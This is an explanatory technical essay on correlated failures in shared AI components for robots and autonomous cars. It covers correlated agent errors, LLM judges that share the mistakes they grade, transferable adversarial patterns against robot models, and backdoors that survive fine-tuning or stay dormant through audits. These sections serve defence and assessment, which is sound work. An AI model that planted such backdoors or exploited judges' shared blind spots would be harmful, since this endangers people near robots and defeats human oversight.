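To recover the hidden errors, A's team needs a log of every correction, with the sensor data from several seconds before and after it and the action the planner was about to take. The team can then replay each case in a closed-loop simulator without the correction. Many corrections will turn out to be unnecessary, because supervisors often act early. If A's log contains 300 corrections and the simulated car hits someone in 90 of the replays, the team should count 91 failures, the 90 simulated collisions plus the one real incident. The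 accuracy of that count depends on how well the simulator predicts pedestrians' reactions.

The log should also cover automatic protections, such as emergency stops, restarts and rejected commands. The blown fuses in Chicago were such a record, although nobody had read them that way. An assessor should look for minor faults that cluster around new users, new places or new weather, because that is when people and machines do things the designers did not expect.

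B's failures are also worth studying because they can reveal faults that A has always had. Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force rule that required contractors for space systems to report failures in other systems with similar hardware. They thought the full programme would be impractical for commercial products but suggested that government agencies could require similar information from manufacturers.

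### Taking the protections away in simulation

If nobody kept a log, the team can look for masked faults by switching off protections in a simulator, starting with the ones that A has and B lacks.

Switching them off one at a time may not be enough. Suppose A has a radar brake and a separate lidar brake, each of which independently catches 9 in 10 of the network's dangerous errors, and the network makes 10 such errors in 10,000 simulated encounters. With both brakes on, the team would expect 0.1 collisions and would probably see none. With either brake off, it would expect one collision, which is too few to distinguish from chance. With both off, it would expect 10. A team that ran only the single tests could conclude that neither brake matters much, even though together they prevent almost every collision.

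B's team can also add errors on purpose, which is called *fault injection*, to set a limit on position errors and to find out which protections catch an error. For example, the team could delete a pedestrian from the network's output for one second in each of 200 simulated encounters. If the robot still stops in 190 of them because of a simple lidar rule, then the rule catches about 95 percent of such errors, and B depends entirely on the network in the other 10 encounters.

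The test also checks the log. If the log contains no trace of those 190 errors, it won't contain real ones either, so a clean log from A would be only weak evidence that there were no errors.

Fault injection finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought to inject. Testing the Therac-25 by typing slowly would not have revealed its fault. The errors corrected in A's log are good ones to inject because they actually occurred.

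### Two systems that agree and are both wrong

Companies often run two systems on the same case and call in a person only if the answers differ. This works if the systems rarely make the same mistake. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this check misses.

The system uses three agents to sort records of network traffic into four levels of severity. One agent uses a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, and another looks for the most similar past records. The third compares their answers, chooses between them and decides which cases to send to a human analyst. The two predicting agents use different models, but they learned from the same data and use the same 30 features of each record.

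On 82,332 test records, each of the two predicting agents was wrong just under 20 percent of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4 percent of records, 3.53 times the 3.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. Of the system's 17,000 errors, 57.2 percent occurred when the two agreed, so a rule that sends cases to an analyst only when the agents disagree would have missed these.

The system was still more reliable when its agents agreed. The published counts imply an error rate of about 14 percent when they agreed and 64 percent when they disagreed. But if two equally accurate agents failed independently, they would be wrong in at most about 5.5 percent of the cases where they agreed, so someone who assumed independence would have trusted the agreement far too much.

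The most dangerous errors rate an attack as less severe than it is. After the third agent's decision, 90.6 percent of these errors were in cases where the first two agents agreed. The share is this high partly because the third agent picks the more severe answer whenever the first two disagree, which removes most of the dangerous errors in those cases. If the system had averaged the first two agents' predictions instead, about 41 percent of its dangerous errors would have been in cases where they agreed. Under either method, a check for disagreement would miss the same 1,625 dangerous errors.

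Improving one agent made the check weaker. With a larger random forest, accuracy rose by about half a percentage point, but the agents disagreed less often (on 13.8 percent of records instead of 15.3) and dangerous errors rose from 1.83 to 2.18 percent. The researchers also changed the feature set, so the larger forest may not be the only cause. How often the agents err together also varies with the task. When they used hospital records to predict whether diabetes patients would return, joint errors were only 1.30 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

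McDonnell and colleagues also replaced the agent that looks for similar records with another type of model, but this did not always make the errors less alike. On network traffic it did, and dangerous errors fell. On the hospital records, the new model's errors were much closer to the random forest's, and dangerous errors rose by 3.1 points.

The overlap can be far greater when agents share a model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one language-model agent hand its work to another in 18,000 trials. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed in 90.0 percent of the trials in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between the two agents' failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not weaken it significantly further. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers,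 and the result needs replication.

The easiest way to find errors in cases where the systems agree is to check a sample of those cases. In McDonnell and colleagues' data, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 41 errors. A team can also focus on cases where the systems agree but appear uncertain. The third agent sent a case to an analyst if both others called it normal but their underlying probabilities were spread over several answers. This covered 6.8 percent of records and reduced dangerous errors by about half a percentage point, assuming the analysts got every case right. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* also advises treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

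### Judges that share the mistakes they are judging

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. A judge model without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned the same false claim as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine models judged the written answers of others to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate they are:

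similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3 percent of them. If they actually agree on 90.7 percent, their similarity is about 0.5. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and the full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

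Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate judges resemble accurate models. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the small Qwen scored 41 percent and the Llama 51 percent.

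Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. The models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

Ghanem proposes a check that works for any reviewer, human or machine. It divides the share of the builder's own flaws that the reviewer misses by the share it misses of flaws planted by someone else. Suppose one copy of a model writes B's planner code and another copy reviews it. If the reviewer misses 30 of the first copy's 50 flaws but only 10 of 50 planted by an engineer, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the two copies have the same blind spots. The planted flaws have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the ratio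 will measure the difference in difficulty instead.

### When the shared network writes the answer key

Labeling camera images by hand is expensive, so a company may have a trained network draw the boxes around people and then treat those boxes as correct. If B's team tests a network against labels from A's network and both networks miss a person, the test does not count the miss because that person has no box in the labels.

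Suppose the images contain 1,000 people. A's network misses 80 of them, so the labels contain 920. The network under test misses 100, a true miss rate of 10 percent. The measured rate depends on how many of its misses are also missing from the labels:

| People missed by both | Misses the test counts | Measured miss rate | Correct detections counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (independent) | 92 | 10.0% | 72 |
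| 60 | 40 | 4.3% | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.2% | 0 |

If the two networks fail independently, the measured miss rate is still correct. It falls below the true rate only when they tend to miss the same people. The last column shows a further error, because people whom the tested network finds but the labels omit count as false alarms. A team that picks the network with the best score will therefore tend to pick the one whose misses most resemble those of A's network. If B installs A's network unchanged and runs it on the images it labeled, the measured error is zero.

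Training on these labels can raise the true error while lowering the measured error. In the middle row, the tested network misses 60 people that A's network also misses and 40 that A's network finds. Further training on A's labels trains it to classify the people missing from those labels as background. If the shared misses rise to 75 and the others fall to 35, the true miss rate rises from 10 to 11 percent, but the measured rate falls from 4.3 to 3.8 percent.

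Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on labels written by smaller ones. The larger models improved most on tasks where their mistakes differed from those of the model that wrote the labels. This relation weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models.

To find the missing people, B's team can have annotators label a random sample of images from scratch, without seeing the network's boxes. An annotator who starts from those boxes may check each one and still overlook a person who has none. Suppose the annotators find 200 people, 16 of whom are not in A's labels. The tested network misses 20 of the 200, including 12 of those 16. A's labels would have given a miss rate of 8 in 184, or 4.3 percent. The new labels give 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 15.

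Annotators can also miss a person in a dark coat against low sun. For the hardest conditions, the team can stage scenes with people standing at measured positions, so that it knows where they are without relying on the image.

Hiring an outside laboratory does not solve the problem if the laboratory labels images with the same network. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. He also recommends asking whether a test compares the system with a model's own prediction, a written specification or the need the system is supposed to meet. Tests based on a specification will not catch errors in it. If B's specification leaves out dogs' leads, for example, the tests will too.

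### Weaknesses that somebody could exploit

People can also exploit shared weaknesses. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered to make a model fail, for example by placing a printed pattern in a robot's view. If many products are built on one pre-trained model, a pattern that works against one of them may work against the others.

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) measured in simulation how far such patterns carry over from one group of tasks to others. On OpenVLA, a public robot-control model, seven patterns from one group cut success on three other groups from 53–73 percent to 0–10 percent. On a second model, π0, one pattern cut success on those three groups from 85–95 percent to 8–40 percent, but two others cut it by at most 8 points on two groups and by 15–20 points on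 the third. A company therefore can't assume either way whether an attack will carry over to its product.

The patterns all disturbed how the model represented the robot's own arm, and Wang and colleagues used this to build a defence. The robot's joint sensors measure where the arm is without using the camera, so software can compare that position with where the model appears to locate the arm. If the two disagree, the software keeps the model from using the suspicious part of the image. A real robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a pattern, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the pattern and the defence. The defence assumes that the joint sensors are trustworthy, and it would miss an attack that changed how the model represents an object but not the arm.

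A repair can carry over too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, trained the vision encoders of robot models on two groups of tasks to resist an attack. They then added the resulting change in weights to the encoders of models for two other groups, without further training. The method works only if the encoders have the same design and started from the same weights.

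| Success rate with both cameras under attack | First new group of tasks | Second new group of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Repair carried over | 95.4% | 79.4% |
| Repair carried over, attack adapted to it | 81.2% | 46.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to a company that expects a determined attacker. On a physical robot the gain was smaller, from an average of 20.3 to 45.8 percent. Repairs also differ in how well they protect against other attacks. In a test on OpenVLA, training against one attack raised success under that attack from 0 to 60.4 percent, but success under another kind was only 2.8 percent. With a different training method, success under the two attacks was 74.6 and 73.0 percent. A team that tests a repair only against the attack it was designed for could easily overestimate how well it works.

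Somebody could also disturb the sensor itself. Wang and colleagues cite research on using projected light and lasers to interfere with robots' sensors, but they give no figures. If A and B use the same camera, a light that blinds one will probably affect the other, though the consequences depend on what else each machine can sense. B's team can test the consequences for B safely in simulation by switching off or overexposing one camera at a time and checking that the robot stops.

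### Auditing a shared model before and after fine-tuning

Tampering with a pre-trained model is harder to detect than a printed pattern. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has added to a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In a demonstration described in *TMT* (2026), a robot told to put a carrot in a pot normally did so, but it picked up a knife instead when an eggplant was in view.

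Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but not always. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on pre-trained vision encoders, notes that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or erase tampering. But *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports a backdoor in a base robot model that still worked after users fine-tuned the model on clean data. It succeeded in 95.3 and 91.7 percent of cases in two simulators and 79.8 percent on real tasks, whereas an earlier kind of backdoor succeeded in 32 to 39 percent.

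Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to reveal the tampering. The tampered model succeeded in 95.0 percent of normal tasks, compared with 96.4 percent for standard models. A buyer would need about 3,300 trials of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Even a clear difference would not point to tampering, because training runs vary by that much anyway.

An audit before use should begin with where the model came from. The buyer can check that the file's checksum matches the publisher's, but a match only rules out changes made after publication. The buyer can also ask who supplied the training data and who could change the weights. The auditors should then test the model with unusual objects, patterns and lighting in view, looking for sudden changes in behaviour rather than a lower average score. Nobody can try every possible trigger, so passing these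 tests makes tampering less likely but cannot exclude it.

According to *When Attention Betrays* (2026), a backdoor can stay dormant while the buyer screens a model and become active only after the buyer fine-tunes it. *Poison-then-Hide* describes backdoors designed to do this. The buyer should therefore repeat the audit on the fine-tuned model, which the inventory lists as a separate version, and again after each supplier update.

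Because an audit can miss a backdoor, researchers are also developing software that looks for one while the robot is working and then removes it. In preliminary results from *TMT*, robot models succeeded in 91.8 to 94.6 percent of normal tasks after such a clean-up, depending on the type of backdoor. This suggests the clean-up leaves a model usable, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the tampered models also did well on normal tasks. The buyer also has to test the cleaned model with the trigger present, which is possible only if someone has found the trigger.

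## Limiting shared failures by design and by staged release

Suppose B's team finds that the network it shares with A fails to detect people when the sun is low behind them. The team can improve the shared network, which repairs both machines. It can add a second channel, a separate route from the sensors to the decision to stop, which may detect the person when the first does not. Or it can add a simple monitor, such as a rule that stops the robot whenever the lidar measures something less than a metre ahead. Engineers can verify such a rule far more thoroughly than a network.

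*Diversity* means using different designs, data or sensors so that channels fail on different inputs. Even when this works, if either channel can stop the robot, the robot misses fewer people but stops needlessly more often. Two channels that each raise a false alarm in 1 of 100 encounters will together stop the robot needlessly in nearly 2 of 100, unless their false alarms coincide.

A company can also diversify its fleet by running one network in half of the robots and a different one in the rest. This limits how many robots fail together, but it doesn't make any individual robot safer.

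### What voting gains

Software teams can now get diversity at little cost by having AI models write extra versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. Nogueira and colleagues simulated this voting with the contest programs from their study of joint failures. On average, a single program had a 0.88 chance of passing every test for its problem, compared with 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

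They compared this gain with the gain that the same programs would have produced if their failures had been independent:

effectiveness = actual gain / gain under independence

For groups of five, effectiveness was 0.44, so independent failures would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95. Effectiveness fell to 0.24 when one model wrote all five programs. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69.

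No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The most reliable pair scored 0.97. The study left out the largest models of its time, so these figures may not hold for current models, but a team should still test its best single model before paying to run several.

Ron and colleagues are more optimistic about voting. In their experiment with coding agents, single programs failed on an average of 387 of a million inputs, and groups of three failed on an average of 131. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program. Discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting is useful if nobody knows which program is bad, but it does not help against a mistake that most programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

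### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relies on different sensors instead. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a car with one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each building its own model of the surroundings. Most developers combine all their sensors into a single model, an approach Mobileye considers complementary rather than redundant. To check that each channel can drive on its own, the company ran two development fleets, one for each set of sensors. In the finished car, the cameras are the main channel and the radar and lidar are the backup.

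According to Mobileye, if the two channels fail independently, the chance that both miss a critical object is the product of their individual chances of missing it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the goal as at least 10 million hours of driving between dangerous sensing failures. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000).

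*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's own technical paper, estimates that using approximately independent channels would cut testing from around a billion hours to around 100,000. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, make a similar calculation from German road deaths. With their least demanding safety target, a single system would need about 15 billion kilometres of driving without a fatal error, while two independent channels would need about 260,000 kilometres each.

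The phi coefficient measures how strongly the channels' failures are correlated, and is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. If each channel fails in 1 of 10,000 hours and phi is 0.6, both fail in the same hour about once every 17,000 hours, so adding the second channel less than doubles the time between failures. Raising that time to 10 million hours requires a phi below about 0.0009.

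Gottschalk and his co-authors measured correlations close to 0.60 between the failures of image classifiers, even when the networks differed in training data, design and starting weights. Training the networks to fail on different images could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made each network worse. Giving them different views of the same three-dimensional object, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to allow the full reduction in testing.

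These were small academic image sets, and two views of a handwritten digit resemble each other more than camera and lidar data do. Mobileye has a good physical reason to expect less correlation, because low sun can blind a camera but has little effect on a lidar. But a parked van hides a child from every sensor on the car, and heavy snow can degrade cameras and lidar together. The models from both channels also pass through the same driving rules, so an error in those rules would affect both.

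Tests cannot settle the question directly, because showing with 95 percent confidence that both channels fail together less than once in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours without a joint failure. The argument was meant to avoid that kind of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) conclude in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* that diversity seems to make systems more dependable but does not make them easier to assess. They knew of no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation, and they recommend evaluating the pair as a whole.

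Mobileye's design is therefore a good way to build a safer car, but the company can't calculate the car's safety by multiplying the two channels' separate figures. An assessor should ask for a list of everything that could affect both channels and for staged tests of each item. The car should also log each channel's failures separately, including those the other channel covered, because a log of whole-system failures gives no information about correlation until both channels have failed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a statistical model that allows for dependence between sensor errors, but according to the paper, the benefit of testing channels separately depends heavily on the particular system.

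The channels also need a way to settle disagreements. Mobileye points out that one system may propose turning left, another turning right and a third going straight, leaving no majority. In its alternative to voting, a primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks it, and a fallback supplies another path if the check fails.

### A simple channel that may have no faults

When one of two channels is a simple monitor, the system's safety can be argued without assuming that the channels fail independently. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed this argument for systems such as the emergency shutdown of an industrial plant, and a textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, summarises it. The main channel does the whole job and is too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults. The other channel only brings the system to a safe state and is simple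 enough that it may be *perfect*, meaning it has no fault that could ever make it fail dangerously.

Let p be the main channel's pfd, and let q be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Then:

joint pfd ≤ p × q

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The system fails dangerously only if both channels fail in the same situation.
2. If the simple channel is perfect, that never happens.
3. If it is imperfect, the assessor assumes the worst, which is that it fails every time the main channel fails.
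4. A joint failure therefore requires the main channel to fail and the simple channel to be imperfect. Engineers either left a fault in the simple channel or did not, whatever situation the system meets next, so the assessor can multiply the two probabilities.

Suppose B's network and planner fail in 1 of 100 encounters, and the team is 95 percent sure that its lidar stopping rule is perfect. The probability that both fail in an encounter is then at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. The team could not multiply the figures this way if the second channel were known to fail in 5 percent of encounters, because those failures might include every encounter in which the main channel fails. The probability of both failing could then be as high as 1 in 100.

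In practice nobody knows p and q exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. A misunderstood requirement, for example, could damage both channels. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that a common cause makes both channels fail for certain. With P and Q as the assessor's average estimates of p and q when no such cause is present:

joint pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × P × Q

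In the chapter's example, P and Q are both 0.001 and C is 0.00001, the lowest figure that the British nuclear industry accepts for common causes. The bound is 0.000011, and about nine tenths of it comes from C. Making both channels ten times better would only lower it to about 0.00001. If C for B were 0.001, perhaps because both channels depend on the same brakes, B's bound would rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 670. Separate brakes would then help more than a better network.

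The argument also requires a safe state that the simple channel can reach on its own. A pavement robot can usually stop, but stopping halfway across a road is unsafe, and stopping a car in a freeway lane is worse. The channel's perfection has to include its sensor as well as its code. If the lidar can't detect a dog's lead stretched across the pavement, then q is 1 for that hazard and the bound is p. The team can still use the argument for hazards that the rule covers, such as people and solid objects in the robot's path, but it has to count the rest separately.

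For the same reason, a learned second channel rarely qualifies. A network that recognises people has known errors, so q is 1 and it earns no credit under this argument, even if its errors are rare. It may help a great deal in practice, but the team then has to measure how often both channels fail together. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) think that freedom from faults is plausible for simple monitors in controlled places such as factories and mines. They would not claim it for cars in ordinary traffic, where dangers are harder to detect and braking is not always the safe response.

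The pessimistic assumption in step 3 can make the assessment too optimistic once test results are included. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that failures of the main channel can lead to a prediction that the system is certain never to fail. Suppose the main channel fails once and the monitor stops the robot. Under step 3, an imperfect monitor would have failed too, so the rescue appears to prove that the monitor is perfect, even though a faulty monitor can work most of the time. The assessor should therefore use the bound as a limit before testing and not update it after rescues.

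### One good component or two weaker ones

The argument for keeping one component is that it gets all the company's recordings and repairs. If the company splits its data and staff between two networks, both may be worse.

Suppose one well-trained network would miss 1 person in 10,000, while two networks built with the same total effort would each miss 1 in 1,000. If those two run in the same robot and either can stop it, the pair misses fewer people than the single network only if phi, the correlation between their misses, is below about 0.1. At the 0.6 that Gottschalk and his co-authors found, the pair would miss about 6 people in 10,000.

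The comparison across a fleet is different because the company must also consider how many robots stop at once. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 delivery robots has a total of 100,000 encounters a day. A network trained on all the company's recordings causes a harmful contact in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and a network trained on half the recordings does so in 2 of 100,000. For each network, a condition arises about once a year that stops every robot using it for a day. One in five of those conditions would also stop robots using the other network. The company's assistants can recover 600 robots in a day.

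The third option below keeps the single network and adds a simple monitor to every robot. The monitor prevents nine in ten harmful contacts, but a fault in the monitor itself stops the whole fleet once in ten years.

| Average per year | One network | Two networks, half the fleet each | One network and a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful contacts | 365 | 730 | 37 |
| Days when all 1,000 robots stop | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
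| Days when 500 robots stop | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Robot-days lost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Robots left without help that day | 400 | 80 | 440 |

Using two networks doubles the harmful contacts and does not change the number of robot-days lost. Its only benefit is that fewer robots stop at once, which reduces the number left without help by four fifths. That would matter if hundreds of stranded machines could block ambulances, but it matters much less for small robots that people can walk around. For this fleet, one network with a monitor is clearly the best choice, and hiring more assistants would be a cheaper way for the company to deal with mass stoppages.

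The result depends on how much worse the second network is. If both networks were as good as the single one, splitting the fleet would cause no extra contacts. A company that can buy a second network of equal quality from an outside supplier therefore has a better case for diversity than a company that must divide its own data.

### Shared software or shared infrastructure

When many vehicles fail together, investigators need to know whether the cause was a component inside each vehicle or an outside service they all relied on, such as a mobile network, a map server or a team of remote assistants. To find out, they can ask whether a vehicle with completely different driving software would also have failed.

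In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it explained that the cars had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move. A shared component had failed twice on the same unusual input, and a car with a different prediction module might have avoided the truck. The seven cars that drove into freeway construction lanes in May 2026 also ran the same driving system, and what they did can be explained without any failure outside the cars.

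When a power cut on December 20, 2025 darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

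The power cut was a common cause outside the cars, the rule for when to request help was part of their shared software, and the assistants were shared infrastructure. A second perception network would have made no difference if its requests for help had gone to the same people. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively at dark signals.

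A queue can fail suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars normally ask for help once every five hours, or 200 times an hour in total, and the assistants can answer 600 requests an hour. If a power cut makes each car ask three times an hour, 3,000 requests arrive in the first hour and 2,400 are still waiting at the end of it, even though each car's driving software may be working as designed.

Robotaxis and delivery robots could fail together even if they shared no software. If the same assistants serve both, a robotaxi problem could keep them busy and leave delivery robots stranded on crossings. The inventory of shared components should therefore list assistants, data connections, maps and charging, and the company should test what each machine does when one of these is slow or unavailable.

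### Releasing in stages

A company can also limit shared failures by running a few vehicles first and adding more as those operate without an accident. Bishop and his co-authors worked out how quickly the company can add vehicles. Their method starts with the assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. After a period without accidents, the method gives a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation that the assessor can expect, with a stated confidence, to be free of accidents.

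Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that B has no such fault, and the next stage will involve five times as much operation as B has completed so far. If B does have a fault, the worst case is one rare enough to have had about a 70 percent chance of staying hidden until now. Its chance of staying hidden through the next stage as well is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. The assessor's confidence in an accident-free next stage is then:

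(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 94 percent

A more common fault would probably have shown itself already, and a rarer one would be less likely to cause an accident in the next stage. Bishop and colleagues give the prior confidence needed for 95 percent confidence in the next stage:

| Next stage compared with operation so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
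| Half as much | 72% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| Ten times as much | 93% |

An assessor with only moderate confidence can approve small steps but not large ones. In one example, the assessor has 80 percent prior confidence and needs 90 percent to approve each stage, which allows three times as much further operation as has already been completed without an accident. A company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After those 13 car-months without an accident, it can run the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

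The horizon is measured in vehicle-months of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up sooner. In another example, five vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. That record supports 600 more vehicle-months, which five vehicles would take ten years to use up. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about 10 calendar months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 calendar months.

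Most of the confidence still comes from what the assessor believed at the start. Someone who is 92 percent sure that a system has no faults already gives it at least a 92 percent chance of never having an accident, and accident-free operation raises this only to 95 percent for the next stage. For systems too complex to be free of faults, Bishop and colleagues suggest using a failure rate so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the next stage, but this works only for short stages. The method also stops working after one accident because it assumes there have been none.

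Staged release also assumes that the next stage will resemble the earlier ones, but a few vehicles can't sample every district where a large fleet will operate. A small fleet also can't reveal problems that occur only in a larger one. Ten cars would never have overloaded the assistants in San Francisco, no matter how long they had driven without trouble. Before each expansion, the company should simulate the larger fleet losing power, data connections or assistants.

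### After an update to the shared component

A record of accident-free operation applies to the software version that produced it. Bishop and colleagues' model assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, so it strictly covers only the time between updates. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* also accepts that a software update restarts the validation of a channel. A team that can show the new version is no worse can keep some credit for the old record, but it must show this separately for A and for B.

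| Evidence | What to do after updating the shared network |
|---|---|
| Accident-free operation | Start a new count for each machine |
| Detection scores and confidence thresholds | Measure again on images from each machine's cameras |
| Closed-loop tests | Repeat with each planner |
| Joint failures of A and B | Run both on the same scenes again |
| Share of errors that the monitor catches | Measure again, because the new network makes different errors |
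| Verification of the monitor itself | Keep, if its code, sensor and brakes are unchanged |

The monitor saves the most work here because engineers can improve the network every month without verifying the stopping rule again, as long as the two are really separate.

Updates also need a staged release, because a faulty update can reach every machine on the same day. Suppose a new version makes a robot stop in the road once in 50 days of operation. If the company first installs it on 20 of its 1,000 robots for a week, it has a 94 percent chance of seeing the problem and should expect about three incidents. Updating every robot at once would cause about 20 incidents on the first day. A fault that appears once in 5,000 robot-days would show up in the trial only about 3 percent of the time, but would cause an incident about every five days across the whole fleet. The company therefore has to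 keep watching after the full release and be able to restore the old version quickly.

When an update repairs a dangerous fault, releasing it slowly leaves that fault in every robot not yet updated. The company can restrict operation immediately, as Waymo did with map changes after its floodwater incident, and release the new software in stages. Such restrictions are less likely than new driving software to introduce a new fault, although a map error can also strand vehicles.

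A and B should not receive the same update on the same day unless the old version is dangerous in both. If A's cars run the new network for two weeks first, B's team can study any failures while its own fleet keeps working. Those two weeks don't test the update in B's robots, so people should watch the first robots that get it.
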